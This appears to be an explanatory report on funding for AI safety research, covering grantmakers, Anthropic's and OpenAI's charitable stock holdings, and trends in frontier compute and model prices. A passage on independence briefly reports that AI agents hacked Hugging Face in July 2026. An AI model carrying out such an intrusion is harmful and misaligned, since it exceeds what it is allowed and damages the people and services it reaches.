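| Two years up to 2025, three years from 2026 | $260 million | $509 million | 2.0 |

If every grant lasts two years, the foundation's spending in 2026 is half of what it committed in 2025 plus half of what it commits in 2026, so spending grows only slightly less than commitments. If the foundation switches to three-year grants, spending doubles while commitments nearly triple.

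The rest of the increase comes later. If the foundation's commitments stayed at $1 billion a year after 2026 and all new grants lasted three years, spending would still rise to $667 million in 2027 and $1 billion in 2028.

These figures probably overstate what researchers can spend in 2026, because they include a full year's instalment for every grant, whenever it starts. For example, a two-year grant of $70 million that begins in September covers only about $12 million of spending by the end of December.

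### Longview and the doubled half-year figure

Longview Philanthropy directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice as much as in 2024, according to Manifund. Longview counts as "directed" both grants from funds it holds and grants that donors make themselves on its advice, according to its *AI Grantmaker (Generalist or US AI Policy)* (2025). The total also includes money for other causes. Longview's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* gives an earlier figure of over $50 million for 2025, alongside accounts of its AI and nuclear work.

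Manifund expects about $350 million for 2026. A running total on Longview's website rose by $177 million in half a year, from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026, and Manifund doubled that increase to cover the full year.

Doubling assumes that Longview will direct as much in the second half of the year as in the first. The resulting estimate could be too low for an organisation that is growing quickly, or too high if one or two very large gifts arrived in the spring. August's share of Coefficient Giving's commitments shows how unevenly funding can be spread over a year.

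The starting figure also looks doubtful. Longview's money for 2024 and 2025 comes to roughly $90 million, about the same as the running total at the end of 2025, but that total goes back to 2018 and so should be higher. Perhaps the $60 million includes nuclear and biological risks while the running total covers only AI. Or the website may have been out of date at the end of the year, in which case some of the $177 million belongs to 2025 and Manifund's doubling counts it twice.

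The safer figure for 2026 is $177 million by June, though there is some doubt about when Longview directed the money. Even without the doubling, this is nearly three times the 2025 total.

Some of this money pays for work other than technical research. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund*, the fund raised $20 million between December 2024 and September 2025 and paid out $11.1 million to 18 organisations, whose work ranged from research and engineering to communications and advocacy. US AI policy was one of Longview's main priorities by June 2026, according to its *US AI Policy Grantmaker* (2026).

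### The other funders

Macroscopic gave about $30 million in 2025 and plans to give up to $100 million in 2026. Some of its money goes to policy. With the Astralis Foundation, it is funding about $10 million of work on how countries other than the US and China can help make AI safer. This work can include independent testing of models, but most of it is not technical research. Most grants will be between $100,000 and $2 million, according to the Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026).

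Schmidt Sciences has a clearer technical focus. It started a $10 million programme of foundational AI safety research, which made 27 grants in 2025, averaging about $370,000. Manifund estimates that Schmidt Sciences will provide $20 million in 2026, but Schmidt Sciences hasn't published a total for its latest call for proposals.

The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) has raised $30 million over three years. Manifund lists it at $10 million a year, the average amount raised. AISTOF doesn't report how much it has paid out, so its grants in any one year could be much lower or higher.

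Manifund moved about $6 million in 2025 and $3 million in the first half of 2026. Part of this comes from regranting, in which Manifund gives individuals a budget and lets them choose the recipients. In 2025, 13 regrantors gave away $2 million, and for 2026 Manifund was seeking between $2 million and $5 million. These sums are much smaller than Coefficient Giving's, but they can reach a group early. In 2023, several regrantors gave $143,000 to Timaeus, a new research group that later merged into Resolution.

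Oliver Habryka announced Lightcone Commons, a grant process, in 2026. It uses the same method as SFF but is meant to be easier to apply to and to run four rounds a year. The plan for the first round was to give about $20 million, with recommendations due in October.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 | Overlaps and other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longview Philanthropy | Over $60 million | $177 million by June, or $350 million if doubled | Includes policy and advocacy; the 2025 figure may include nuclear and biological risks |
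| Macroscopic | $30 million | Up to $100 million | Includes AI welfare and policy |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million, estimated | Shares grantees with other funders |
| AISTOF | About $10 million raised per year | About $10 million raised per year | Makes some grants through Manifund |
| Manifund | $6 million | $3 million in the first half | Passes on money from other funders |
| Lightcone Commons | None | About $20 million in the first round | Money from Tallinn, Moskovitz, the Long-Term Future Fund and others |

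If Manifund's second half matches its first, the six funders' giving grows by a factor of 4.4, from about $116 million in 2025 to $506 million in 2026. Counting Longview's money only up to June lowers the 2026 total to about $333 million and the growth factor to 2.9.

Adding these sums to Coefficient Giving's would count some money more than once. Moskovitz also supports Lightcone Commons, while Tallinn's money reaches researchers through both Lightcone Commons and SFF. A donor can also take advice from several organisations, and each may include the same grant in its total.

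*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, SFF and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, among others, as sources of FAR.AI's $30 million in commitments for 2025. Adding that sum to the funders' totals would count the same money twice. The funders' totals may already count some dollars twice, because Open Philanthropy paid to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which passes money on to others.

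Many of these promises may also depend on the value of AI companies. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026), Manifund's founder suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz both have much of their wealth tied to AI, and asks how likely it is that Anthropic, OpenAI and similar companies will lose around 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter cited an estimate of 10% from Anthropic's model Claude and thought the true chance was, if anything, higher. Such a fall could leave donors with less money to renew the large grants of 2026 when they run out.

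## Money expected from Anthropic and OpenAI shares

Much of the money that donors may give to AI safety after 2026 is still held as shares in AI companies. Anthropic listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026 at a value of about $1.5 trillion. The company, its founders and its employees have promised to give away stock. The OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI. Together these holdings are worth several hundred times the roughly $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expected to commit to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2026. However, most of the Anthropic stock can't be sold yet, and its owners have said little about how much will go to safety research.

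### Anthropic's three channels of giving

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each. Before the sale it filed an S-1, a document describing the company to US investors. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) uses that filing to separate three channels for donations: a fund that the company owns, a scheme that matches employees' gifts, and a pledge by the seven cofounders. The table values all three at the $83 offer price. The employee figures are scaled down from an estimate by the news site TechCrunch, which used a price of $95.

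| Channel | Value at $83 a share | How binding it is | When the money can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | Anthropic has transferred the shares, but it owns the fund | No timetable yet |
| Employees' pledged shares | $20 billion | Firm once the shares are in a charitable account | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Company match on those shares | $46 billion | Anthropic has filed the terms | Depends on the employees' gifts |
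| Cofounders' pledge of 80% of their equity | $112 billion | Revocable, with no legal force | Partly from about May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |

The Public Benefit Fund holds 846.8 million shares, which was 5% of Anthropic at the end of June, counting shares that employees and others have a right to but don't yet own. The fund is a limited liability company rather than a charity, so the rule that makes private foundations pay out about 5% a year doesn't apply to it. Anthropic can decide when to spend the money and on what. It has ruled out lobbying and political donations, according to *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026).

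The fund may do little for outside safety researchers. Anthropic told Olson that its work on AI safety and interpretability would continue inside the company, and that the fund was for other giving, such as dealing with AI's effects on jobs. Anthropic's other recent commitments also go to other causes: $200 million for work on the labour market, $150 million for a fellowship that places people at nonprofits, $50 million for charities in the San Francisco Bay Area, and $40 million for a group that campaigns for AI safeguards.

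The fund could still become much larger. Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company to the fund each time the company's value rises 50% above a baseline. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the $83 offer price. The board could first add shares at about $124.50 a share, when 2% of the company would be worth roughly $45 billion.

About half of Anthropic's staff take part in the matching scheme. The company adds three shares for each one that longer-serving employees pledge, and one for each that newer employees pledge. Using a price of $95 a share, TechCrunch valued the pledges at about $23 billion and the match at $53 billion, or $2.30 for every dollar pledged. That average implies that about 65% of the pledged stock qualifies for the 3-to-1 rate. The average match on future pledges will be lower because newer staff get the 1-to-1 rate. akrolsmir, a forum user working on Manifund's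 pay scheme, had noticed the change to the lower rate on Anthropic's careers page, which offered a 1-to-1 match on up to 25% of an employee's equity grant.

Matching in shares uses none of Anthropic's cash, but it leaves other shareholders with a smaller part of the company. Before the listing, Weinberg's *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* reported that the accounts shown to prospective investors included a large non-cash expense connected with this giving. Because investors already know about the expense, the match is more dependable than a statement of good intentions.

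The cofounders' pledge is the largest of the commitments and the least firm. The S-1 calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the cofounders haven't settled the timing, amounts or recipients. TechCrunch left these pledges out of its total for Anthropic's charitable commitments, which came to about $156 billion at $95 a share.

### Lock-ups, donor-advised funds and the share price

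A lock-up stops existing shareholders from selling for a set period after a listing. For most holders of Anthropic shares, it lasts up to 180 days from the prospectus of 18 November, or until 17 May 2027, though it could end sooner, once the company has published its first-quarter results. Many employees also can't give away most of their shares before then (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). The cofounders' lock-up lasts up to 365 days, with an early release for some of their shares at around 180 days.

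In February 2026 Anthropic let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* Even if they had donated the full $6 billion, it would have been less than a tenth of the value of the pledged and matched stock.

Researchers may not receive money until long after the lock-up ends, because many employees are likely to use donor-advised funds, which are accounts that a charity holds on a donor's behalf. Donors get the tax deduction when they put the shares in and can't take them back, but they can wait as long as they like before recommending a grant. Fortune (2026) puts the assets in American donor-advised funds at over $300 billion, of which about a quarter goes out each year.

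Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, thinks the average payout rate is misleading. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a public conversation with Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving, Reich said that the industry doesn't publish payouts for each account. Some donors empty their accounts within a few years, while others leave the money there for life. If one account in four pays out 80% in a year and the others pay nothing, the average is 20%. The charity that holds the account also earns fees on the balance, so it gains by keeping the money invested.

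Reich expects young, busy employees to put off their decisions about giving. Adam Nash, whose company Daffy offers donor-advised funds to Anthropic staff, told Pollard that people working in AI already see its effects and are giving now. Nash has a commercial interest in the answer, but he has also seen how some of these customers behave. Records of what employees give after May 2027 should show whether Reich or Nash is right.

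Until donors can sell, the amount they have to give depends on a single share price. Anthropic opened at $111.50 on its first day and closed at $87.64 two trading days later. Each $1 change in the price changes the combined value of the fund, the employees' pledges and the match by about $1.6 billion. By that measure, Anthropic's charitable commitments lost about $39 billion in value over three sessions, many times what all funders have ever spent on AI safety.

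### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation has a 26% stake in OpenAI and the power to appoint the company's board. Olson values the stake at $130 billion, based on a company valuation of $500 billion. *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026) puts it at about $220 billion, based on a valuation of $850 billion.

The OpenAI Foundation plans to give away $1 billion in 2026, which is 0.8% of its stake at the lower valuation and 0.5% at the higher one. A private foundation of the same size would have to pay out $6.5 billion to $11 billion. Berger noted in Asterisk that the OpenAI Foundation is still technically a public charity, which has no such requirement, but suspected it would eventually become a private foundation.

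According to Manifund's figures, the foundation had approved over $750 million by late September, about three quarters of its target, but had paid out just under $200 million, about a fifth. Reich pointed out that the foundation could legally meet the target by moving money into a donor-advised fund. Berger doubted that it would try, and thought it would say that it wasn't allowed to.

These totals cover all of the foundation's programmes, not only safety. For example, it hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient Giving to lead its work on using AI to prevent and treat disease. Its "AI resilience" programme is closer to technical safety, and Berger told Smith that Coefficient Giving had funded a lot in that area too. But resilience also includes preparing society for AI, and the $750 million isn't broken down to show how much is for model safety. If a tenth of it went to model safety, that would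 be $75 million. A third would be $250 million, which is more than Coefficient Giving's total for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024.

### A forecast of $37 billion a year

Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe, published the best-known forecast of AI philanthropy in May 2026. She added up three pools of money totaling about $370 billion and assumed that their owners would want to spend 10% a year, or $37 billion a year for all causes. She calculated that the figure would be closer to $100 billion if the companies doubled in value and donors spent 15%.

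The listing makes it possible to check the pools.

| Pool | Ransohoff, May 2026 | After the listing, at $83 a share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $220 billion | $220 billion, or $130 billion at the lower valuation |
| Anthropic's cofounders | $90 billion | $112 billion |
| Anthropic's employees, with the match | $60 billion | $66 billion |
| Public Benefit Fund | Not yet announced | $70 billion |
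| **Total** | **$370 billion** | **$468 billion, or $378 billion** |

The total has held up, partly by luck, because the Public Benefit Fund was created after Ransohoff wrote her forecast. Anthropic's value rose by about two thirds between the forecast and the listing, from $900 billion to $1.5 trillion, but the cofounders' pledge grew by only about a quarter. Ransohoff had assumed that they owned 13% of the company, whereas a pledge worth $112 billion implies about 9.3%. The employees' pool also grew far less than the company's value.

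The 10% payout is harder to defend when applied to all of the pools. Ransohoff called it conservative, because foundations pay out 5–9% of their assets a year and donor-advised funds 20–25%. Berger thought 10% was "not a crazy assumption", but warned that the range of possible outcomes was much wider than a single figure suggests. Reich countered that in earlier waves of new wealth, rich people had kept giving away only 1% to 1.5% a year.

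These rates describe different kinds of money. Reich's rate applies best to wealth that people still own and could keep, such as the cofounders' shares. Once shares are in a donor-advised fund, they can only go to charity, so the record of such funds is the better guide. The OpenAI Foundation has its own plan, at least for 2026.

Using a separate rate for each pool gives a much lower total. The cofounders would give $1.7 billion a year at 1.5%, and the employees' pledges and the match would produce about $13 billion at 20%. Adding the OpenAI Foundation's planned $1 billion brings the total to about $16 billion, less than half of Ransohoff's forecast. This total includes nothing yet from the Public Benefit Fund. Most of the money would come from the employees, who own the smallest of the pools.

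The sceptics have some historical support. *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026), by the donor adviser Geneva Global, recalls similar excitement about the Giving Pledge, donor-advised funds and MacKenzie Scott's giving, and predicts that this wave will be less transformative than people expect. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives had managed to give away most of their fortunes, but he thought AI donors' sense of danger and promise might lead them to give with more urgency.

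Reich also gave a reason the forecast might be too low. Many people at Anthropic expect AI to transform society within a decade or so. If they also think this will create great abundance, or that a catastrophe could happen first, they have a strong reason to spend now. This argument applies more to AI safety than to most other causes, because safety research done after the transformation would come too late.

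Much lower guesses circulated before the listing. In one online discussion among effective altruists, a commenter guessed that Anthropic's employees would donate between $250 million and $1 billion in total, with perhaps $100 million in the first few years. The commenter reasoned that even people who take well-paid jobs so they can donate typically give about 5% of their income, and that most of the shares belong to senior staff, who might be more selfish than average. Others replied that the 3-to-1 match had given early employees an unusually strong reason to pledge, and that these employees were the most likely to share the movement's values.

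Given the pledges, that guess is now too low as a forecast of all giving. If employees gave just 5% of the $23 billion they pledged, that would be $1.15 billion before any match. For technical safety alone, however, $100 million over a few years is still possible.

Another early estimate shows how quickly such figures go out of date. akrolsmir multiplied a rumoured $60 billion value for Anthropic by a series of fractions to get $90 million. The same fractions applied to $1.5 trillion give $2.25 billion, so the company's growth alone raised the estimate by a factor of 25. The fractions may also be wrong.

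### What might reach technical safety research

For technical safety, a third number is needed:

yearly funding = pool × yearly payout × share for technical safety

The employees' pledges and the match are the best pool to start with because they are more secure than the cofounders' pledge. Anthropic may also keep the Public Benefit Fund away from outside safety research, but nothing suggests it will do the same with the pledges and the match. At $95 a share, they are worth $76 billion. The middle row of the table uses Ransohoff's 10% payout, and the other two rows use Reich's figure for the wealthy and a typical rate for donor-advised funds.

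| Yearly payout | 1% for technical safety | 5% for technical safety | 20% for technical safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | $11 million | $57 million | $228 million |
| 10% | $76 million | $380 million | $1.5 billion |
| 20% | $152 million | $760 million | $3.0 billion |

At a 10% payout, a 1% share would add less than a tenth to what Coefficient Giving expected to commit in 2026. A 5% share would provide slightly more than Coefficient Giving committed in 2025, and a 20% share would exceed its forecast for 2026. The highest figure in the table is more than 250 times the lowest.

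How much of this money will go to technical safety is unknown. Employees' pledges don't bind them to a cause, and those who want to help others effectively may choose malaria nets, animal welfare or AI policy work instead. Berger expects historically large increases in giving to AI safety, but told Smith that Coefficient Giving had basically no idea how much of the money it would handle, because Anthropic's donors are a collection of individuals. He also expected donors to give well under half of the new money on the advice of existing organisations like his.

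Little of this money can arrive before the middle of 2027. If payments began on 17 May at the steady rate in the middle of the table, about $240 million would go out by the end of the year, compared with $380 million over a full year. The full-year figure assumes a price of $95 a share. It would be $332 million at $83 a share and $190 million if the price fell to half of $95.

The listing could raise safety funding sharply when payments begin, without making it grow quickly for long. If the pool of shares paid out 10% a year, each year's payment would be 10% smaller than the last unless the share price rose or employees pledged more. Without new pledges, the price would have to rise by about 67% a year for payments to grow by 50% a year.

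Ransohoff warned that donors may not find enough projects they want to support, which would leave the money unspent, and Coefficient Giving says it already has too few staff to assess grants. Some donors, including Coefficient Giving, have already adjusted to the expected money. Jeff Kaufman, who directs a biosecurity project, argued in late 2025 that if a large increase in donations was coming, a dollar given beforehand was worth more than one given afterwards. Donors who follow this reasoning give sooner, so part of the windfall's effect may already show up in the 2026 totals.

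The new money has one advantage over the grants that FTX promised before it went bankrupt. Kaufman told Transformer that recipients wouldn't have to return donations from Anthropic shares if the industry collapsed, since employees had earned the shares legitimately. A crash would still reduce future donations.

### Depending on the companies under study

Outside researchers are useful partly because they can report bad news about a company's models. Critics worry that researchers will find this harder if their salaries and compute are paid for by people whose wealth depends on that company. One commenter quoted by Transformer expected donors from the AI industry to be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them" and to favour charities that share their interests. The commenter also warned that groups taking the money could lose public trust even if their work was sound.

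Donors could have this influence without pressuring any researcher, by preferring work that makes AI safer while development continues and leaving out groups that want to stop it. According to Transformer, PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute were unlikely to get much of the money. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of serving Anthropic's interests and refusing to fund her group for that reason.

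Coefficient Giving does have ties to the company. Dustin Moskovitz invested in Anthropic early on, and Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the organisation, now works at Anthropic and is married to its co-founder Daniela Amodei. Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit from it personally, as a spokesperson told The New York Times. This removes the personal gain, but a charity that holds Anthropic shares still has more to give when the price goes up. Berger rejected the idea that his organisation was the "Anthropic Foundation" and said that it tried to share notes with everyone. (Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Transformer.)

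The conflict of interest is greatest for groups that test a company's models or check its safety claims. In February 2026 Anthropic updated its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will manage risks from its models. The new version recommends reviews by independent bodies with no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky, who led the revision, acknowledged that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations for the nonprofits best placed to do such reviews.

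Some groups have rules about accepting money from AI companies and their staff. METR refuses money from AI companies, their executives and people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. It told Transformer that it is stricter in practice and has turned down donations to stay impartial. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies. When Transformer looked in March 2026, the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published policy on donations from the companies' employees.

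Strict rules on which donations a group accepts protect its credibility but limit its funding. If METR can't accept much of the Anthropic money, its compute budget might not grow even if the field's total funding rises a lot. METR could still benefit indirectly if the new donors took over grants to other groups and existing funders moved their money to METR.

Leif Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford, told Transformer that paying people to hold you accountable always carries risks, and that without industry-wide accountability, companies would find competitive pressure hard to resist. But he said he trusted most Anthropic employees to honour their pledges, and would be very enthusiastic if they used the money to improve their own industry, which they understand better than almost anyone.

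Berger also argues for philanthropy on the grounds of independence. In July 2026, AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and OpenAI brought in Redwood Research as one of two main outside groups to analyse the breach. Berger told Smith that such expertise wouldn't exist without donors, because governments move slowly and companies shouldn't regulate themselves. The example supports having outside experts, but it can't show whether they would be as frank about a company whose employees funded most of their work.

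The source of the money also matters more for some kinds of research than for others. A team that develops a way to detect deception in open-weight models can publish its code, so others can check the result regardless of who funded it. When an evaluator has private access to an unreleased model, the public has to trust its account. Employees' donations are therefore less of a problem for open-weight research than for private evaluations.

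## How fast frontier compute and its price have moved

Most public figures on the compute behind frontier models come from Epoch AI, which measures how expensive experiments are becoming. Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of safety research, also funds Epoch AI, most recently with the $68 million grant. Epoch AI publishes its data for free, and anyone can redo its calculations. But most outside estimates start from the same data, so they are only partly independent checks.

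### The largest training runs

Epoch AI estimates the compute of each model from its size and training data, or from the chips and time its developer used. It estimates that the training compute of the five largest language models at any date has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020 (90% range 4 to 6), or doubled about every five months. Compounded over six years, a factor of 4 multiplies compute by about 4,000 and a factor of 6 by about 47,000.

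The largest run in that summary is xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Larger runs may well exist. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) warns that there is little data after early 2025 on closed models, whose parameters outsiders can't download. The growth factor of 5 is therefore better supported for the years up to 2024 than for 2026.

OpenAI's total computing capacity provides a rough check on the trend in training runs. The company disclosed that its data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted these figures to the equivalent of about 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2023. Capacity therefore grew about fourfold a year, slightly slower than the trend in training runs. The total includes chips used to run models for users,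 so training compute alone could have grown faster or slower.

An experiment that uses a fixed fraction of the largest training run's compute grows with that run. One ten-thousandth of Grok 4's compute is 5 × 10²² FLOP. If the trend of fivefold annual growth holds, the same fraction of the largest run a year later will be 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

### From FLOP to dollars

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert training compute to dollars with this formula:

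cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

The steps before the last multiplication give the number of GPU-hours. For the H800, a version of the H100 made for China, they use a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. They assume that training achieves 15% to 35% of that speed and that a GPU-hour costs between $1.50 and $3.

At 25% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour, an experiment with one ten-thousandth of Grok 4's compute takes about 56,000 GPU-hours and costs $112,000. Across the ranges for utilisation and hourly price, the cost runs from $60,000 to $281,000. Reinforcement learning costs more per FLOP because generating attempts uses the chips less efficiently. At 5% utilisation and the same $2 price, the experiment would cost about $560,000.

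Estimates of growth in the cost of frontier training runs vary more than estimates of growth in their compute. Epoch AI currently estimates that the cost grows by a factor of 3.5 a year. The doubling time in Cottier and Rahman (2024), *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months*, is equivalent to a factor of 2.8 a year.

Poleg's chart in *The price of the frontier*, based on Epoch AI's database, suggests slower growth in recent years. It tracks the inflation-adjusted cost of the most expensive training run to date, which has risen about tenfold since GPT-4's release in March 2023. That is equivalent to doubling every year through July 2026. Growth by a factor of 3.5 a year would have produced a 65-fold increase.

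But the data can't show a new record if nobody has an estimate for the newest models. If Grok 4 still holds the record, the tenfold rise took two years and four months, a factor of 2.7 a year. Growth measured from GPT-4 will also look slow if that model was unusually expensive for its time. The cost of the largest runs may therefore have grown by less than a factor of 3.5 a year since 2023, but the missing estimates make it impossible to be sure.

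### Research compute and final training runs

These series count only the final training run, which produces the model a company releases. Before that, the company tests ideas at different scales, generates artificial training data and trains models it never releases. Denain and Wu compared spending on final runs with total spending on research and development (R&D) compute at three companies.

| Company and period of R&D spending | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs | R&D compute spending per dollar of final runs |
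|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $10.40 |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $4.40 |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $8.10 |

MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, disclosed their spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the models each company had released, allowing for a three-month delay between spending and release. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values for utilisation, prices and unknown model sizes.

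MiniMax's higher share depends on one uncertain estimate, for the video model Hailuo 02. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% range of 6.4% to 23.5%. That share is probably too low, because Denain and Wu removed the cost of training the video models but couldn't remove the cost of the research behind them.

The shares are of dollars spent. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often. The companies don't break down the rest of their R&D spending into experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models, so the share for unreleased models is unknown.

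Comparing an outside team's budget with the cost of a company's final runs understates the gap between them. At OpenAI in 2024, final runs were about a tenth of R&D compute spending, so a team that spends one ten-thousandth of the cost of the final runs has about one hundred-thousandth of the company's R&D compute budget. Measured against R&D spending, the team is further behind, but it doesn't necessarily fall behind faster. It would do so only if final runs were a shrinking share of R&D spending, and about a year of data from each of three companies is too little to tell whether they are.

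Developers behind the frontier can avoid some of this research by copying. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that training on a stronger model's outputs could cut the compute a developer needs severalfold, though probably not tenfold. Many open-weight models come from developers with much less compute than the leading companies. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Outside researchers who retrain the newest open-weight model are therefore usually working with one that took less compute to train than frontier models of the same date.

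### Company budgets

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Media reports put its 2025 spending on cloud compute at $16 billion, which is consistent with that increase. Both figures include the cost of running models for customers, so they can't be compared directly with the $5 billion of R&D compute in 2024.

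Anthropic spends less on compute and infrastructure than OpenAI, but its spending has grown faster, by a factor of about 4 a year compared with 3 for OpenAI. It spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

Epoch AI expected both companies' computing capacity to grow about fourfold in 2026. Dividing that by the threefold increase in OpenAI's spending suggests that its capacity per dollar would rise by a factor of about 1.3. This estimate is rough because the capacity figure is a forecast for the end of the year, while the spending figure covers the whole year.

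Such growth can't continue indefinitely. OpenAI and Anthropic probably had 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and quadrupled their compute each year while the world total tripled, they would have about 80% of it within five years. After that, they could grow little faster than the world's supply of chips. Spending on AI chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. Even so, Epoch AI expects the trends in training to continue through 2030.

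### Chip prices and rental prices

Epoch AI measures price-performance by dividing the combined peak speed of all the AI chips sold in a quarter by the money buyers spent on them, so widely sold chips count more than rare ones. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, performance per dollar grew by 49% a year after inflation, with a 90% range of 36% to 66%. Without the inflation adjustment, it grew by 45% a year, which is the better figure to compare with grant totals in ordinary dollars.

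Price-performance improved unevenly, rising by only 6% a year until mid-2024 and then roughly doubling each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The average is the same over a longer period. The GB300, a Blackwell chip from 2025, offers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 from 2016, an improvement of about 1.49 times a year.

A small research group may not get the full benefit. The series uses the peak speeds that manufacturers advertise, and it prices Google's and Amazon's own chips at roughly what those companies pay to have them made, which is less than outsiders would pay. A group that stays with an old chip also gains much less. Epoch AI's estimate of the H100's price fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, about 7% a year.

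However, FLOP per dollar may understate the improvement for long agent runs, because inference depends heavily on how fast a chip can move data in and out of memory. Epoch AI took memory and communication between chips into account and found that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year, while computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6. Both figures describe the same supply of chips, so agent work per unit of computing capacity rose by a factor of about 1.8.

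Hourly GPU rental prices rose by about 30% between the start of 2026 and May. Epoch AI thought the most likely cause was demand for compute from OpenAI and Anthropic. For a team that kept renting the same chip, price-performance fell to about 0.77 (1 / 1.3) of its level at the start of the year, while the long-term trend in chip purchases would have led the team to expect an improvement.

Rental prices also depend on how they are measured. In mid-October, an index of actual transactions put an H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The advertised price was 29% higher, a gap about as large as the price rise earlier in the year. A group without the bargaining power to get a discount may pay closer to the advertised price.

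Newer chips do more work per hour but cost far more to rent. At the end of November, the B200, another Blackwell chip, had an "implied" rental price of $9.52 an hour, and the newer B300 cost $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At the two October prices for the H100, a B200 would have to do between 2.7 and 3.5 times as much work per hour as an H100 to be the cheaper choice. This comparison is rough because the prices come from different dates and methods, but it suggests that renters may have missed much of the improvement that Epoch AI measured in chip purchases.

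### The falling price of a fixed level of capability

Frontier training has become more expensive, but the cost of having a model perform a known task has fallen quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess. It fell by 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year.

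In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series scored 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test at PhD level, for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question. The cost of asking 10,000 questions thus fell from about $3,000 to $4.

The cost fell 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics. The decline slows as a capability gets older. When a model first reaches a given score, the cost of reaching it falls about 75-fold a year, but two years later it falls only 4.7-fold a year. A team that repeats an old test each year can therefore expect to save less than a team that waits a year to test a new capability.

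Other studies also find that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen rapidly. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that it fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, and an earlier estimate by Epoch AI ranged from 9 to 900 a year, depending on the score. These studies all track the cheapest model that reaches a given score. Researchers can switch to that model if they only need one that performs that well, but not if they are studying a particular model.

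Prices across the whole market have fallen much more slowly. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used thousands of prices and benchmark scores to estimate how list prices changed for models of the same capability. At constant capability, the price per token fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%, but it didn't fall at all in the first seven months of 2026. All of the decline came from more capable models entering the market at similar prices.

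Zhu's figure doesn't refute the 13-fold estimate, because it measures the price of a token across the market, while Roodman and Bye measured the cost of an answer from the cheapest suitable model. An answer can become cheaper through a lower price per token, fewer tokens or both. Zhu found no clear decline in the price per completed task, but the token counts came from a single measurement in mid-2026, and they covered only 14 of the 87 models on the cost frontier in Epoch AI's data. Zhu therefore says that this result can't be used to test the 13-fold estimate.

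One reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that AI companies were losing money, so their investors might be subsidizing part of the fall in prices. Another expected the cost of open-ended work to fall more slowly, because it includes repeated attempts and human checking. This objection matters more for safety tests with long agent runs than for multiple-choice questions.

### Why cheap answers don't make training equally cheap

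The 13-fold figure measures what a customer pays to use a finished model. The developer has already paid to train it and can spread that cost over millions of users. Researchers who train or fine-tune a model pay for all the compute themselves. Fine-tuning the same model on the same text takes the same number of FLOP every year, so its cost falls only when FLOP get cheaper.

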